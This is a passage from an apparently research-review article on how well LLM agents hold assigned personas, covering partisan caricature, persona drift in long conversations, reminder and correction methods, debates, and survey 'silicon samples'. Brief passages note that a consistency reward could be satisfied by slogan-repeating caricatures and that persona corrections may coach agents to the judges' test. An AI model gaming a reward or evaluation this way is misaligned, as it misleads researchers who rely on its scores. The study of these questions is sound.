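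The method uses three sets of 100 texts. Suppose the persona is a conservative and the topic is health. The model writes comments on health by a conservative, comments on health by "a person", and comments by a conservative with no topic given. The method then tests whether a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, can tell the first set from the second. If it can't do better than guessing, the persona has made no detectable difference and the texts can't be a caricature. Cheng and colleagues report results only for GPT-4, and the classifier could tell the two sets apart for all 15 personas.

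The second step measures exaggeration. The program finds the words that best distinguish the conservative without a topic from the person discussing health, and converts them to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Subtracting the average for the health words from the average for the conservative words gives a direction, $V$, that runs from topic to persona. The program then measures how closely each set of texts points in that direction (its cosine similarity with $V$) and rescales the result:

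$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{\text{both}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}{\cos(S_{\text{persona}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}$$

For example, if the similarities were −0.2 for the person discussing health, 0.3 for the conservative without a topic and 0.1 for the conservative discussing health, $E$ would be $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. $E$ is 0 when the comments resemble anyone's comments on health, and 1 when they resemble what the model writes about being conservative when it has no topic.

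In simulated forum comments, "conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas, along with nonbinary, Black, Hispanic and Middle-Eastern people. Broad topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and health produced the most. Uncontroversial topics also produced more caricature than controversial ones, and this gap was widest for the conservative and liberal personas. A partisan persona may therefore be least realistic when discussing everyday subjects such as sleep or back pain, which is a problem for simulating ordinary social media, where most posts aren't about elections. Nudo and colleagues collected only replies about politics, so their data can't show this.

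However, a high $E$ doesn't prove that the output is unrealistic, since some real conservatives bring politics into a discussion of health. The method compares the model only with itself, and finding out how often real conservatives do this requires data from people. The method can also miss stereotypes. The comments GPT-4 wrote as women scored low for caricature even though they included praise for a new vacuum cleaner.

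### Why the agents exaggerate

Nudo and colleagues attribute the overuse of slogans and party labels to how models are trained. Slogans and labels help predict the text around them, so a model trained to predict text comes to rely on them heavily and then overproduces them. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it is incomplete. Predicting tweets well also requires learning how rare hashtags are, so a model that had learned only to predict tweets well would not put a hashtag in 83 percent of its replies.

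The later training that turns a model into an assistant may be a bigger part of the problem. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to detect the imitations. Models without assistant training were harder to detect. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were among the best clues, and hashtags were especially useful for detecting the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Assistant training may teach models to write tweets that the user who asked for them will easily recognize as tweets. That would also explain why DeepSeek V3 used the most hashtags when it had no real tweets to imitate.

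Safety training could explain why agents given only a political score were so polite. Developers train assistants not to insult people, and a score such as 0.7 is less likely to override that training than 30 angry tweets are. Nudo and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the toxicity results well. But the score also doesn't indicate how rude the user is, so even a model without safety training would have no basis for matching the user's rudeness. Running the same prompts on versions of one model with and without safety training would distinguish between the two explanations.

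A model's own political leaning probably matters too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models during role-play and found that they averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.34 on conservative ones. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 on politicians' posts and found that most favoured posts by US Democrats and opposed those by Republicans. The first table in this section fits this pattern. With past tweets in the prompt, all six models wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users did, and fewer pro-Republican ones. Since DeepSeek V3 almost always took the Republican side when writing for Republicans, much of the surplus probably comes from its replies for neutral or mildly partisan users. But a left-wing leaning can't explain why DeepSeek V3's Republican agents were so uniformly Republican.

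That uniformity may come from the prompt. The 30 tweets all came from a collection about the election, so the agent saw nothing the user had written about work, sport or family. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller history might have given different results. In a survey-based simulation by Michailidis and colleagues, with models including GPT-5.4-mini, adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to the personas did not reduce political polarization, although removing partisan sentences did. So a little non-political material may not be enough, but one sentence about soccer is a very weak substitute for a person's ordinary posts. A better test would give the agent 30 tweets that match the user's usual mix of topics, with perhaps three about politics.

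### Are right-leaning personas distorted more?

Nudo and colleagues report that language models consistently tend to caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but their data support this only weakly. They cite a slight surplus of overused hashtags in DeepSeek V3's pro-Republican replies. But the share of DeepSeek replies with any hashtag was about 11 times the human share for Republicans and 19 times for Democrats. Neither ratio is precise, because the human shares are based on only a few dozen replies each.

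The reply counts also point the other way, since the agents overproduced pro-Democratic replies but not pro-Republican ones. This is a different kind of distortion, however, because a model could turn too many moderate users into Democrats and still portray Republicans more crudely than Democrats.

The results from Cheng and colleagues are better evidence for the claim. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both the forum and an interview setting, while "liberal" was not among the top five in either. If models' default views are liberal, a liberal persona changes the text less, and a measure that uses the default as its baseline will show less exaggeration. The conservative persona may therefore be cruder, or just further from the model's default. Comparing posts by agents and real users on both sides, with the same topics and a similar strength of partisanship, would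 settle which explanation is right.

### What past posts add to a written profile

A written profile is an alternative to past tweets, which may make agents exaggerate. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a task called conditioned comment prediction, in which a model has to predict a user's actual reply to a post. The model is given a profile of the user written by a larger model, up to 29 of the user's earlier replies with the posts they answered, or both.

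The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 650 English-speaking users of X. Distance measures how much the generated reply differs in meaning from the real one, so lower is better. The fine-tuned version was trained on replies by 3,800 other users.

| Information about the user | Distance, original model | Distance, fine-tuned model | Length compared with real replies, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
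| None | 0.615 | 0.418 | 4.4 times |
| Profile | 0.513 | 0.407 | 4.9 times |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 | 1.1 times |
| Profile and past replies | 0.420 | 0.397 | 1.1 times |

Past replies helped the original model much more than the profile did, and adding the profile to them barely helped. With the profile alone, the model wrote nearly five times as much as the real users, so its replies didn't look like replies on X. The fine-tuned model, given both the profile and past replies, made a good prediction for a post complaining that Skittles had gone "woke". It wrote "Now I know why I never liked them", and the real user had answered that they had never really liked Skittles and now knew why.

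The fine-tuned column suggests that past replies help largely by showing the model how people on X reply in general. A fine-tuned model with no information about the user did as well as the original model with all of it, at a distance of 0.418 against 0.420. Giving the fine-tuned model the user's information reduced the distance by only another 0.021. Schwager and colleagues recommend including other people's replies when a user's own are unavailable, which makes sense if an agent mostly needs to learn the format.

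Pagan and colleagues found much the same with a different measure. Adding a written persona did little to make replies harder to detect as AI-written, and sometimes made them easier. Including ten of the user's own replies as examples lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The classifier was still right about 75 to 85 percent of the time on the best set-ups without assistant training, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

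The model reply that sounds most human is rarely the one closest in meaning to what the real person wrote. Pagan and colleagues had the models write 20 candidates for each reply, then selected the one closest in meaning to the real reply and, separately, the one most likely to pass as human. The two choices matched only 5 to 10 percent of the time, when chance would give 5 percent.

Past posts can bring an agent's length, wording and subject closer to the user's while making its politics too one-sided, so these results are compatible with the exaggeration that Nudo and colleagues found. Neither Schwager's distances nor Pagan's detection rates measure partisanship. For an agent that has to post, examples are still the better choice, but its share of neutral replies should be compared with the user's. The comparison of profiles and past replies used a model with only 8 billion weights, and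 larger models may do better with a profile alone. In German and Luxembourgish, even fine-tuning didn't reliably bring the three small models' replies closer in meaning to the users' own.

### Do the agents reason like partisans?

A real partisan also judges arguments differently depending on who makes them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing information to reach a conclusion you already want. For example, a voter may support an energy bill mainly because their party's leaders do. An agent that only adds party slogans to its posts would not show this.

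*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues that reports human-like motivated reasoning in models with assigned personas. In that study, traits such as political affiliation and gender affected how the models performed tasks. Pate and colleagues' own results were more negative. They took four experiments originally run on a total of 8,558 people and repeated them with ten models, including o3-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 4. The experiments varied what participants learned about a policy, such as which party supported it, and whether they would have to justify their party loyalty or their opinion. The models' opinions did not vary across these conditions as people's had. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four comparisons.

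Most of these runs had no persona, so they show little about partisan agents. Pate and colleagues added personas, including party, strength of party attachment and ideology, in only one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes. The rank correlations with the human results were all below 0.24 and not significant. But with only 12 conditions, even a moderate correlation can fall short of significance, as GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 without a persona did. The models without personas had also supported both technologies in almost every condition, which left little room for any effect to show.

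The two studies can both be right. A party label may push an agent toward its party's usual conclusions, as Dash and colleagues' work suggests, without making it respond to a party endorsement or a warning as a person would. Another experiment that Pate and colleagues repeated would test this more directly. Some participants saw tax and education proposals with the usual party endorsements, and others saw them with the endorsements reversed. A loyal partisan should tend to follow the party even when it backs the opposite of its normal policy, whereas an agent that has only learned its party's positions should stick to the policy. Pate and colleagues ran this experiment without party personas, so their results don't show which a partisan agent would do.

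## Do personas last over long conversations and many posts?

An agent can fail to keep its persona in several ways. It may behave differently each time it is started. It may lose its traits as a single conversation grows longer. Or it may gradually stop resembling its description over weeks of posting, even though every call includes the persona again. Researchers have tested fresh starts thoroughly and long conversations fairly well, but they have hardly tested long series of posts, which most social media simulations produce.

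### Starting the same persona again

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a large test of fresh starts, used personas with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), whose symptoms include distractibility, restlessness and impulsiveness. ADHD suits this test because psychologists have a rating scale for it with matching versions for the person and an observer. The study tested personas with low, moderate and high levels of symptoms on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.1, GPT OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

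In each of 3,473 runs, the model described a typical workday in character and then rated itself. Three language models that had not seen the persona rated the description. Both ratings range from 0 to 36. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models'.

| Persona | Self-report: mean | Self-report: standard deviation | Observers: mean | Observers: standard deviation |
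|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| None | 14.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The persona accounted for 92 percent of the variance in self-reports and about 90 percent of the variance in observer ratings. The choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent of either.

The figure of 92 percent sounds like a measure of stability, but it also depends on how far apart the personas are. From the means and standard deviations in the table, the variance between personas comes to about 118 and the variance within them to about 9.4. Suppose that the personas had been only a third as far apart and each had varied just as much from run to run. The variance between them would then be nine times smaller, and the share would fall considerably:

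$$\frac{118}{118+9.4} \approx 0.93, \qquad \frac{13.1}{13.1+9.4} \approx 0.58$$

The standard deviations are a better guide. Strong and weak personas scored much the same each time, while moderate ones varied more. Some of the variation came from the prompt's format. Moderate personas averaged 21.1 when the prompt used words for how often a symptom occurs, but 15.1 when it used ratings out of seven, although Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues intended the two formats to be equivalent. Most people are near the middle of most trait scales, so a simulated public would consist mostly of moderate personas, which are the hardest to reproduce.

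### Fading within one conversation

In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. In each, the agent talked about its workday with another model, which asked simple follow-up questions and offered no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the agent rated itself and the three observer models rated the conversation.

Agents with the high-symptom persona gave themselves similar scores throughout, averaging 28.2 after turn 6 and 28.4 after turn 18. Over the same period, their observer ratings fell by 3.5 points, from 17.5 to 14.0. Observer ratings for moderate personas fell by 2.4 points. The drop for the high-symptom persona varied considerably by model, from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

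A fall of 3.5 points on a 36-point scale is noticeable, but most of the persona's effect remained. Agents without a persona scored 1.4 after turn 6 and 1.8 after turn 18, so the gap between the strong persona and no persona shrank from 16.1 points to 12.2, about three-quarters of its earlier size.

The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of a lasting persona than they seem. The persona description was still in the prompt, and the questionnaire covered the same symptoms, so the model could answer correctly even if it had shown none of them for the last ten turns. A researcher who uses a questionnaire to check on agents during a simulation would miss this kind of drift.

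The size of the fall is uncertain because the observers rated everything the agent had said so far. If they averaged over the whole conversation, the last few turns must have been weaker than the score of 14.0 suggests. But they may have judged long texts differently from short ones, and their agreement with each other dropped from 0.83 to 0.69.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having judges rate only the latest four messages. Its agents played students with moderate or high ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. They ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, which are among the newest models tested for drift. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. On a longer version of the scale, from 0 to 54, the average score fell 72 percent, from 27.5 in the first four messages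 to 7.6 in the last four.

Some of this may not count as losing the persona. A student who has already told a friend about forgetting her homework may move on to talking about the weekend, and have less reason to mention such things. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested how much the conversation itself matters, using five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in nine-turn conversations. In some, a partner model generated its own follow-up questions. In the others, the student answered fixed questions about a lecture, group work and homework, each followed by two standard requests to explain further. The simulated students drifted in the free conversations, and the fixed questions reduced drift by up to 97 percent.

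The questions may have given the student a reason to show symptoms she otherwise wouldn't have mentioned, or they may have brought up situations described in the persona prompt and so made the model use that part of the prompt again. In an open conversation, both have the same effect on the score, but the difference matters for realism because a person with ADHD still has it after talking about something else for ten minutes. None of these experiments had real students hold the same conversation, so we don't know how much a human speaker's ratings would have fallen.

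### A hundred rounds in character

Fourteen replies is short for an agent that may run for days. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) extended the test to more than 100 rounds, each with one user message and one reply. They used eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. They tested seven models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron.

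They compared two kinds of dialogue. In one, the user interviewed the character about its life, asking, for instance, what its favourite book was. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

Measuring a personality at many points in such a dialogue is awkward. If the researcher asks the test questions during the dialogue, they become part of it and may influence everything that follows. Running a separate long dialogue for each question would avoid this but cost far too much. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instead recorded each dialogue once and cut it at $n = 10$ evenly spaced points. For a dialogue of $t$ rounds, the pieces have lengths

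$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i\,t}{n-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$$

A 102-round dialogue gives openings of 0, 11, 22 and 34 rounds, and so on up to the full 102. The program sends the model the persona, one opening and one test question, as if the dialogue had just reached that point, and repeats this for every combination of opening and question. Because the questions are the same at every length, any change in the answers must come from the preceding dialogue. Each model needed only 36 long dialogues, covering eight characters and a version with no persona, two sorts of dialogue and two orders of the user's messages.

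The test questions included a Big Five interview. As the dialogues grew longer, the characters' scores moved away from their reference values and toward the scores of the same model without a persona. This happened faster when the user made ordinary requests. A judge model's ratings of the characters' style and knowledge followed the same pattern. But answers to questions about the character's own background got worse at a similar rate in both kinds of dialogue.

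The characters' vocabulary also became more ordinary. Luz de Araujo and colleagues collected the word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's usual ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. After the full dialogue, there were 41 percent fewer of these patterns. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first answered in character when asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds, it refused, as a cautious assistant might.

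None of the dialogues filled the model's context window, so the persona was in the prompt the whole time. Larger models drifted less, but the effect remained significant in all of them.

### Why agents return to their default

The usual explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier text when it computes the next token. The weights add up to 1, so a longer conversation leaves less for the persona. If every token had equal weight, a persona of $p$ tokens followed by $h$ tokens of conversation would receive a share of

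$$\frac{p}{p+h}$$

If a model spread its attention equally over all tokens, a 200-token persona would get 20 percent of it after 800 tokens of conversation, but only 0.3 percent after 64,000. Real attention is far from equal, so this is only a rough picture. Leins and colleagues trace the idea to 2024 work by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Li's team found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B chatted with a copy of itself, and proposed a change to the model that guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention.

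Dilution alone can't explain the newer results. In the experiment with fictional characters, requests for recipes and travel plans caused more drift than interviews did, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. The ADHD agents could still describe their symptoms accurately late in the conversation. The model could therefore still use the persona when a question called for it, but the persona's influence on its other replies weakened.

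Dilution also doesn't explain why agents drift toward the ordinary assistant and not toward some other character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, recorded the average activations for each role, and then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the default assistant was very close to one end, near the consultants and reviewers, with bards and ghosts toward the other. When they repeated the analysis with traits, calm and methodical characters were on the assistant's side and flippant or bitter ones were on the opposite side.

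To measure this directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the roles from those of the default assistant. Pushing a model's activations slightly away from the assistant made it adopt other personas more readily. Maintaining an assigned persona may therefore require keeping the model away from the assistant default it was trained towards, and further away for a bitter or flippant persona than for a calm one.

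This is indirect support at best, because Lu and colleagues mainly studied drift away from the assistant role. Models with no assigned character left that role when a user was emotionally distressed or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, but stayed in it when asked coding and how-to questions. The second finding fits the faster loss of character in dialogues full of practical requests. But the first means that long conversations don't always lead back to the assistant, and a persona that spends its time in emotional arguments may drift toward something else.

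Some drift comes simply from how messages are labelled. When two agents talk, the program labels each message as the agent's own or its partner's. If both agents receive the same transcript with the same labels, one can treat the other's words as its own and begin to copy them. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) stored the conversation with the speakers' names and relabelled it for each agent as "self" and "partner". This reduced drift in GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, and human reviewers found no copying afterwards.

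Luo and Laban measured drift by asking the agent about its worries, feelings and motives before and during the conversation, then calculating how much the meaning of the answers had changed. In their setting, one agent seeks help from the other, so this measure would wrongly count a client who feels less anxious after good advice as having drifted.

### Reminders, corrections and retraining

If the persona loses influence because so much text follows it, repeating it near the end of the prompt should help. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. They inserted the full persona or a two-sentence reminder to follow it, either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the agent's score had moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model identified symptoms that had become too weak or too strong and wrote a correction for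 them of two to four sentences. Each insertion stayed in the prompt for only one reply.

| What the agent received | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
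| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All the interventions helped, but none stopped the drift. Intervening only after drift appeared had no consistent advantage over the fixed schedule, which doesn't require paying judges to monitor every agent.

The percentages in the last column cover only the period after the second of the seven ratings, when the insertions could first have an effect, and the agents had already lost several points by then. Over the whole conversation, agents with specific corrections lost 7.7 points, compared with 19.9 for agents without any help. That reduction of about 61 percent is smaller than the 87 percent measured after the second rating, but it is still by far the best result.

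The improvement may also be less general than it seems, because the model that wrote the corrections could see the judges' scores for each symptom, and those same judges' scores were the measure of success. If the judges had noticed no restlessness in the last few messages, the correction might tell the student to mention drumming on her desk, and the next score would go up. The higher score could reflect a better portrayal of the student or just coaching for the test. To find out, researchers would need judges who used a different scale, or human readers who said whether she still seemed like the same person.

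Resending the full persona had a strong but short effect. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the agent had just received its persona again and fell by an average of 5.2 when it hadn't, though the second figure includes the steep initial decline before the first resend. Resending the persona five times instead of three made little difference to the overall fall, but this comparison isn't very informative because both schedules included a resend just before the last rating.

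The persona was in the system prompt in all of these conversations, including those without insertions. Most of the assigned behaviour can therefore disappear even when a program sends the persona with every call. Whether the behaviour lasts seems to depend on how much conversation follows the persona and what that conversation is about.

Developers can also train a model to stay in character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored whether each line of a dialogue fitted the persona, whether lines contradicted each other, and whether the model's answers to questions about its beliefs stayed the same. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring output, and reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent.

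Training with a consistency reward risks producing caricatures. An agent that puts the same party slogan into every post would do very well on the first two scores, because it always fits its persona and never contradicts itself. The reward gives a model no reason to include the off-topic and out-of-character moments that real people have. Anyone who uses such a reward for social simulation should also check the trained agents against human data.

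### Do political agents keep their side in a debate?

The drift studies on ADHD and fictional characters don't cover politics, where the main evidence comes from debates. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 2024 experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues. A Republican agent, a Democrat agent and an unaffiliated agent debated divisive subjects and rated their own attitudes throughout. With the models of the time (Mistral 7B, Solar 10.7B and InstructGPT), the agents' attitudes converged on left-leaning positions regardless of assigned identity.

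Bandaru and colleagues ran similar ten-round debates on abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. They used Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5. To avoid relying on self-ratings, they had another model, Mistral 7B, score each statement from 1 to 7. The Democratic and neutral agents started close to each other and mostly stayed there, while the Republican agents moved toward them.

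The Republican agents may have been returning to the model's own leaning. The neutral persona gives some idea of that leaning, since in its simplest form it was only "You are Sam, an American". But a Republican agent in these debates also faced two opponents, because the neutral agent sounded much like the Democrat, and real people often give way to a majority too. The prompt for the closing statement also asked agents to reflect any changes of opinion, and the Republicans made a larger final shift after the closing statement was announced.

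Debates between agents of the same party help separate these explanations. If only the model's own leaning mattered, Republican agents should drift left when debating each other, just as they did in mixed-party debates. Bandaru and colleagues found that agents who shared a party became more extreme on some topics, an effect that Taubenfeld and colleagues had not found earlier. Bandaru's result comes from Llama 3.2 alone, but it suggests that the other agents in a debate can influence an agent more than its model's leaning does.

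More recent models differ in how their stances change during a debate. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. After each turn, the agents rated their own stance from 1 to 5. When the two agents ran on different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move toward the middle from either side, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement ended up more supportive of it than when they started. Grok 4.1 agents kept a strong supporting stance.

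Grok's result may partly reflect the model's own leaning rather than adherence to an assigned side. When Ko and Geiping let two copies of a model discuss the topics without assigned sides, Grok settled on relatively supportive answers. A Grok agent assigned the supportive side could therefore hold that position without following its persona.

The partner's model also affected how agents wrote. Ko and Geiping compared each agent's final style with the style it would have reached in conversation with a copy of itself. They scored the difference from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete shift to the partner's usual style). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. An agent's stability therefore depends partly on its partner, and a persona that lasts with one partner may not last with another.

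None of these debates clearly shows that an agent has lost its political persona, because debates are meant to change minds. A Republican who concedes a point on background checks for gun buyers may still be a Republican. The agent's assigned opinion has changed, but we don't know whether it would vote differently or express more warmth toward Democrats. To show that the persona has drifted, researchers would have to measure both of those too, preferably in conversations where nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

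### Consistency across different tasks

An agent can also lose its persona when the task changes. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) tested this with five open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. Each persona specified happiness or sadness, an occupation, a set of Big Five traits, or a political position. Each agent answered questionnaires, wrote an essay and Facebook updates, and replied to questions such as what music it liked, with and without a follow-up. GPT-4o then judged which traits the texts expressed.

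The researchers summarised the judgements with normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are split between the possible labels $x$ in the set $X$:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if every answer from a left-wing persona comes across as left-wing, and 1 if half come across as right-wing. A split of 92 to 8 gives about 0.40. Averaged over the tasks, entropy ranged across models from 0 to 0.26 for happiness personas, from 0.25 to 0.42 for Big Five personas and from 0.36 to 0.70 for political ones. Agents had particular trouble with antagonism and low conscientiousness, the traits furthest from an assistant's helpful manner.

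Political personas appear to be the least consistent kind here, but much of this comes from how Reusens and colleagues scored neutral answers. They counted an answer with no visible leaning as if it were split evenly between left and right. An agent that answers ten questions about music without mentioning politics therefore gets the worst possible score, although most voters would answer the same way. The researchers recognise that the persona was not visible in such answers. Their inconsistency scores are a fair measure of how often politics shows, but zero is the wrong target for someone building realistic agents.

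The agents were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and Facebook updates. In the chat tasks, they were no more consistent on traits in their persona than on other traits.

### Does the fiftieth post still fit the persona?

The agents wrote all 20 Facebook updates in answer to a single request, which also told them to reflect the person's character. The updates show that a model can write a varied batch of posts in one voice, but they don't show whether it would return to that voice the next day, after reading other people's posts.

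Many simulators try to prevent drift by building a new prompt for every action or session. For example, the program in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) restores an agent's persona and a record of its past behaviour each time the agent becomes active. This should help, because the model never has to act on a persona it was given 50 rounds of conversation earlier, but it isn't evidence that the agents stay consistent.

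In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) come closest to testing whether personas last on a simulated network. They built each persona from a real Moltbook agent's name, biography and up to five earlier posts. Each time an agent became active, about 30 times in a 100-step run, its prompt also included a one-line reminder of its voice. The agents ran on five open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, and they gave the same persona to different models in different runs.

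Personas made a recognisable difference to the wording of texts, but a much smaller one than the models did. A program that looked only at features of the wording could identify the persona behind a text 33 percent of the time, about 14 times as often as by chance, and the model 92 percent of the time.

That 33 percent success rate doesn't show whether the trace lasts. The personas could have been equally recognisable throughout, or easy to recognise in the first ten posts and almost impossible to recognise in the last ten. Training the program on early posts and testing it on late ones would distinguish these cases. Even then, a match would show only that an agent still wrote as it had earlier, not that an agent described as extraverted still came across as extraverted.

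*PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of social platforms, uses "self-consistency" to mean how often an agent correctly recognises its own posts. Its agents did so 56 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for random choice. An agent could score well on this measure while its posts moved steadily away from its profile, so the result doesn't show whether personas last.

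There is very little direct evidence on whether Big Five and political personas last over many posts. None of these measures compares an agent's early and late posts with the traits or leaning it was supposed to have. The comparison would need batches of posts, because even people's behaviour is steady only when averaged over many moments. If an agent was meant to be quarrelsome, a single gentle post would not be evidence of drift, but a steady decline in quarrelsomeness from one batch to the next would be.

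Until someone makes that comparison, we have to rely on the ADHD and fictional-character studies. They are most relevant to agents with long, continuous sessions, such as those on OpenClaw, and to traits that differ sharply from an assistant's manner. A disorganised or hostile persona, like a student who can't concentrate, is far from that manner and would very likely fade in a similar way. A warm, conscientious persona is so close to the default that it could disappear without anyone noticing.

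These results are a poor guide to party loyalty. A model can look up a party label in its prompt whenever a post mentions an election, much as the fixed questions about school kept bringing the students' symptoms back. A partisan agent may therefore hardly drift on a feed full of political news, but it might soon lose its distinct voice in a long chat about gardening. The famous characters are also a special case, because the models had read about Michael Scott and HAL 9000 in training. For an invented persona, such as the 45-year-old woman who objects to the cycle lane, a model has only the prompt to draw on.

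## Do persona-based survey answers match those of real people?

Surveys are the easiest way to compare personas with people. Each answer can come from a fresh prompt, so the persona doesn't fade as it might in a long conversation, and researchers often already have human answers to the same questions. Researchers call an agent that answers in place of a person a "synthetic respondent" and a set of them a "silicon sample".

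Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples in 2023. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, had it answer as each of them, and compared its answers with the real ones. The two were often close, which persuaded many researchers that a model might stand in for a cross-section of the public. Some of the agreement may have been easy to achieve, though, because it isn't hard to guess how someone voted if their background includes their party.

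### Agents built from two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gave the model far more than a few background facts, which leave out most of what a person thinks. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, selected to resemble the population in age, race, education, politics and other respects. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the program put the whole transcript into the prompt and told the model (GPT-4o in this version) to imitate that person.

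Participants and agents both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered them again two weeks later. People often change their answers even in that time, and Park and colleagues didn't want to blame the agents for it, so they calculated

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the agent matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

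Suppose a woman gives the same answer both times to 144 of the 177 questions, or 81 percent, and her agent matches her first answer on 122 of them, or 69 percent. These percentages are close to the real averages of 81.25 percent for people and 68.85 percent for agents. The agent's normalised accuracy is its matches divided by hers, or $122/144 \approx 0.85$. The well-known figure of 85 percent therefore means that agents matched people's answers about 85 percent as often as people matched their own, not that agents got 85 percent of the answers right.

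Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. If a participant answers "agree" to a question four times in five and "neutral" otherwise, more or less at random, she will repeat her own answer with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. An agent that always answers "agree" will match her with probability 0.8, which gives a normalised accuracy of $0.8 / 0.68 \approx 1.18$. An agent that scores 0.85 is therefore somewhat further from the best possible score than it seems.

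The more useful comparison is with agents that had less information. Agents given only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which is 0.14 lower than agents given the interview. Agents given a paragraph participants had written about themselves scored 0.70, no better than those given the four facts.

In a later revision of the paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. It matched 60.4 percent of participants' answers when given demographic facts, 69.4 percent when given the interview, and 72.8 percent when given both the interview and survey responses. Participants matched their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. Using the interview and survey responses closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's match rate with demographic facts and participants' own consistency.

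The agents did more than look up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The agents also didn't need the full two-hour interviews, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent after the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript.

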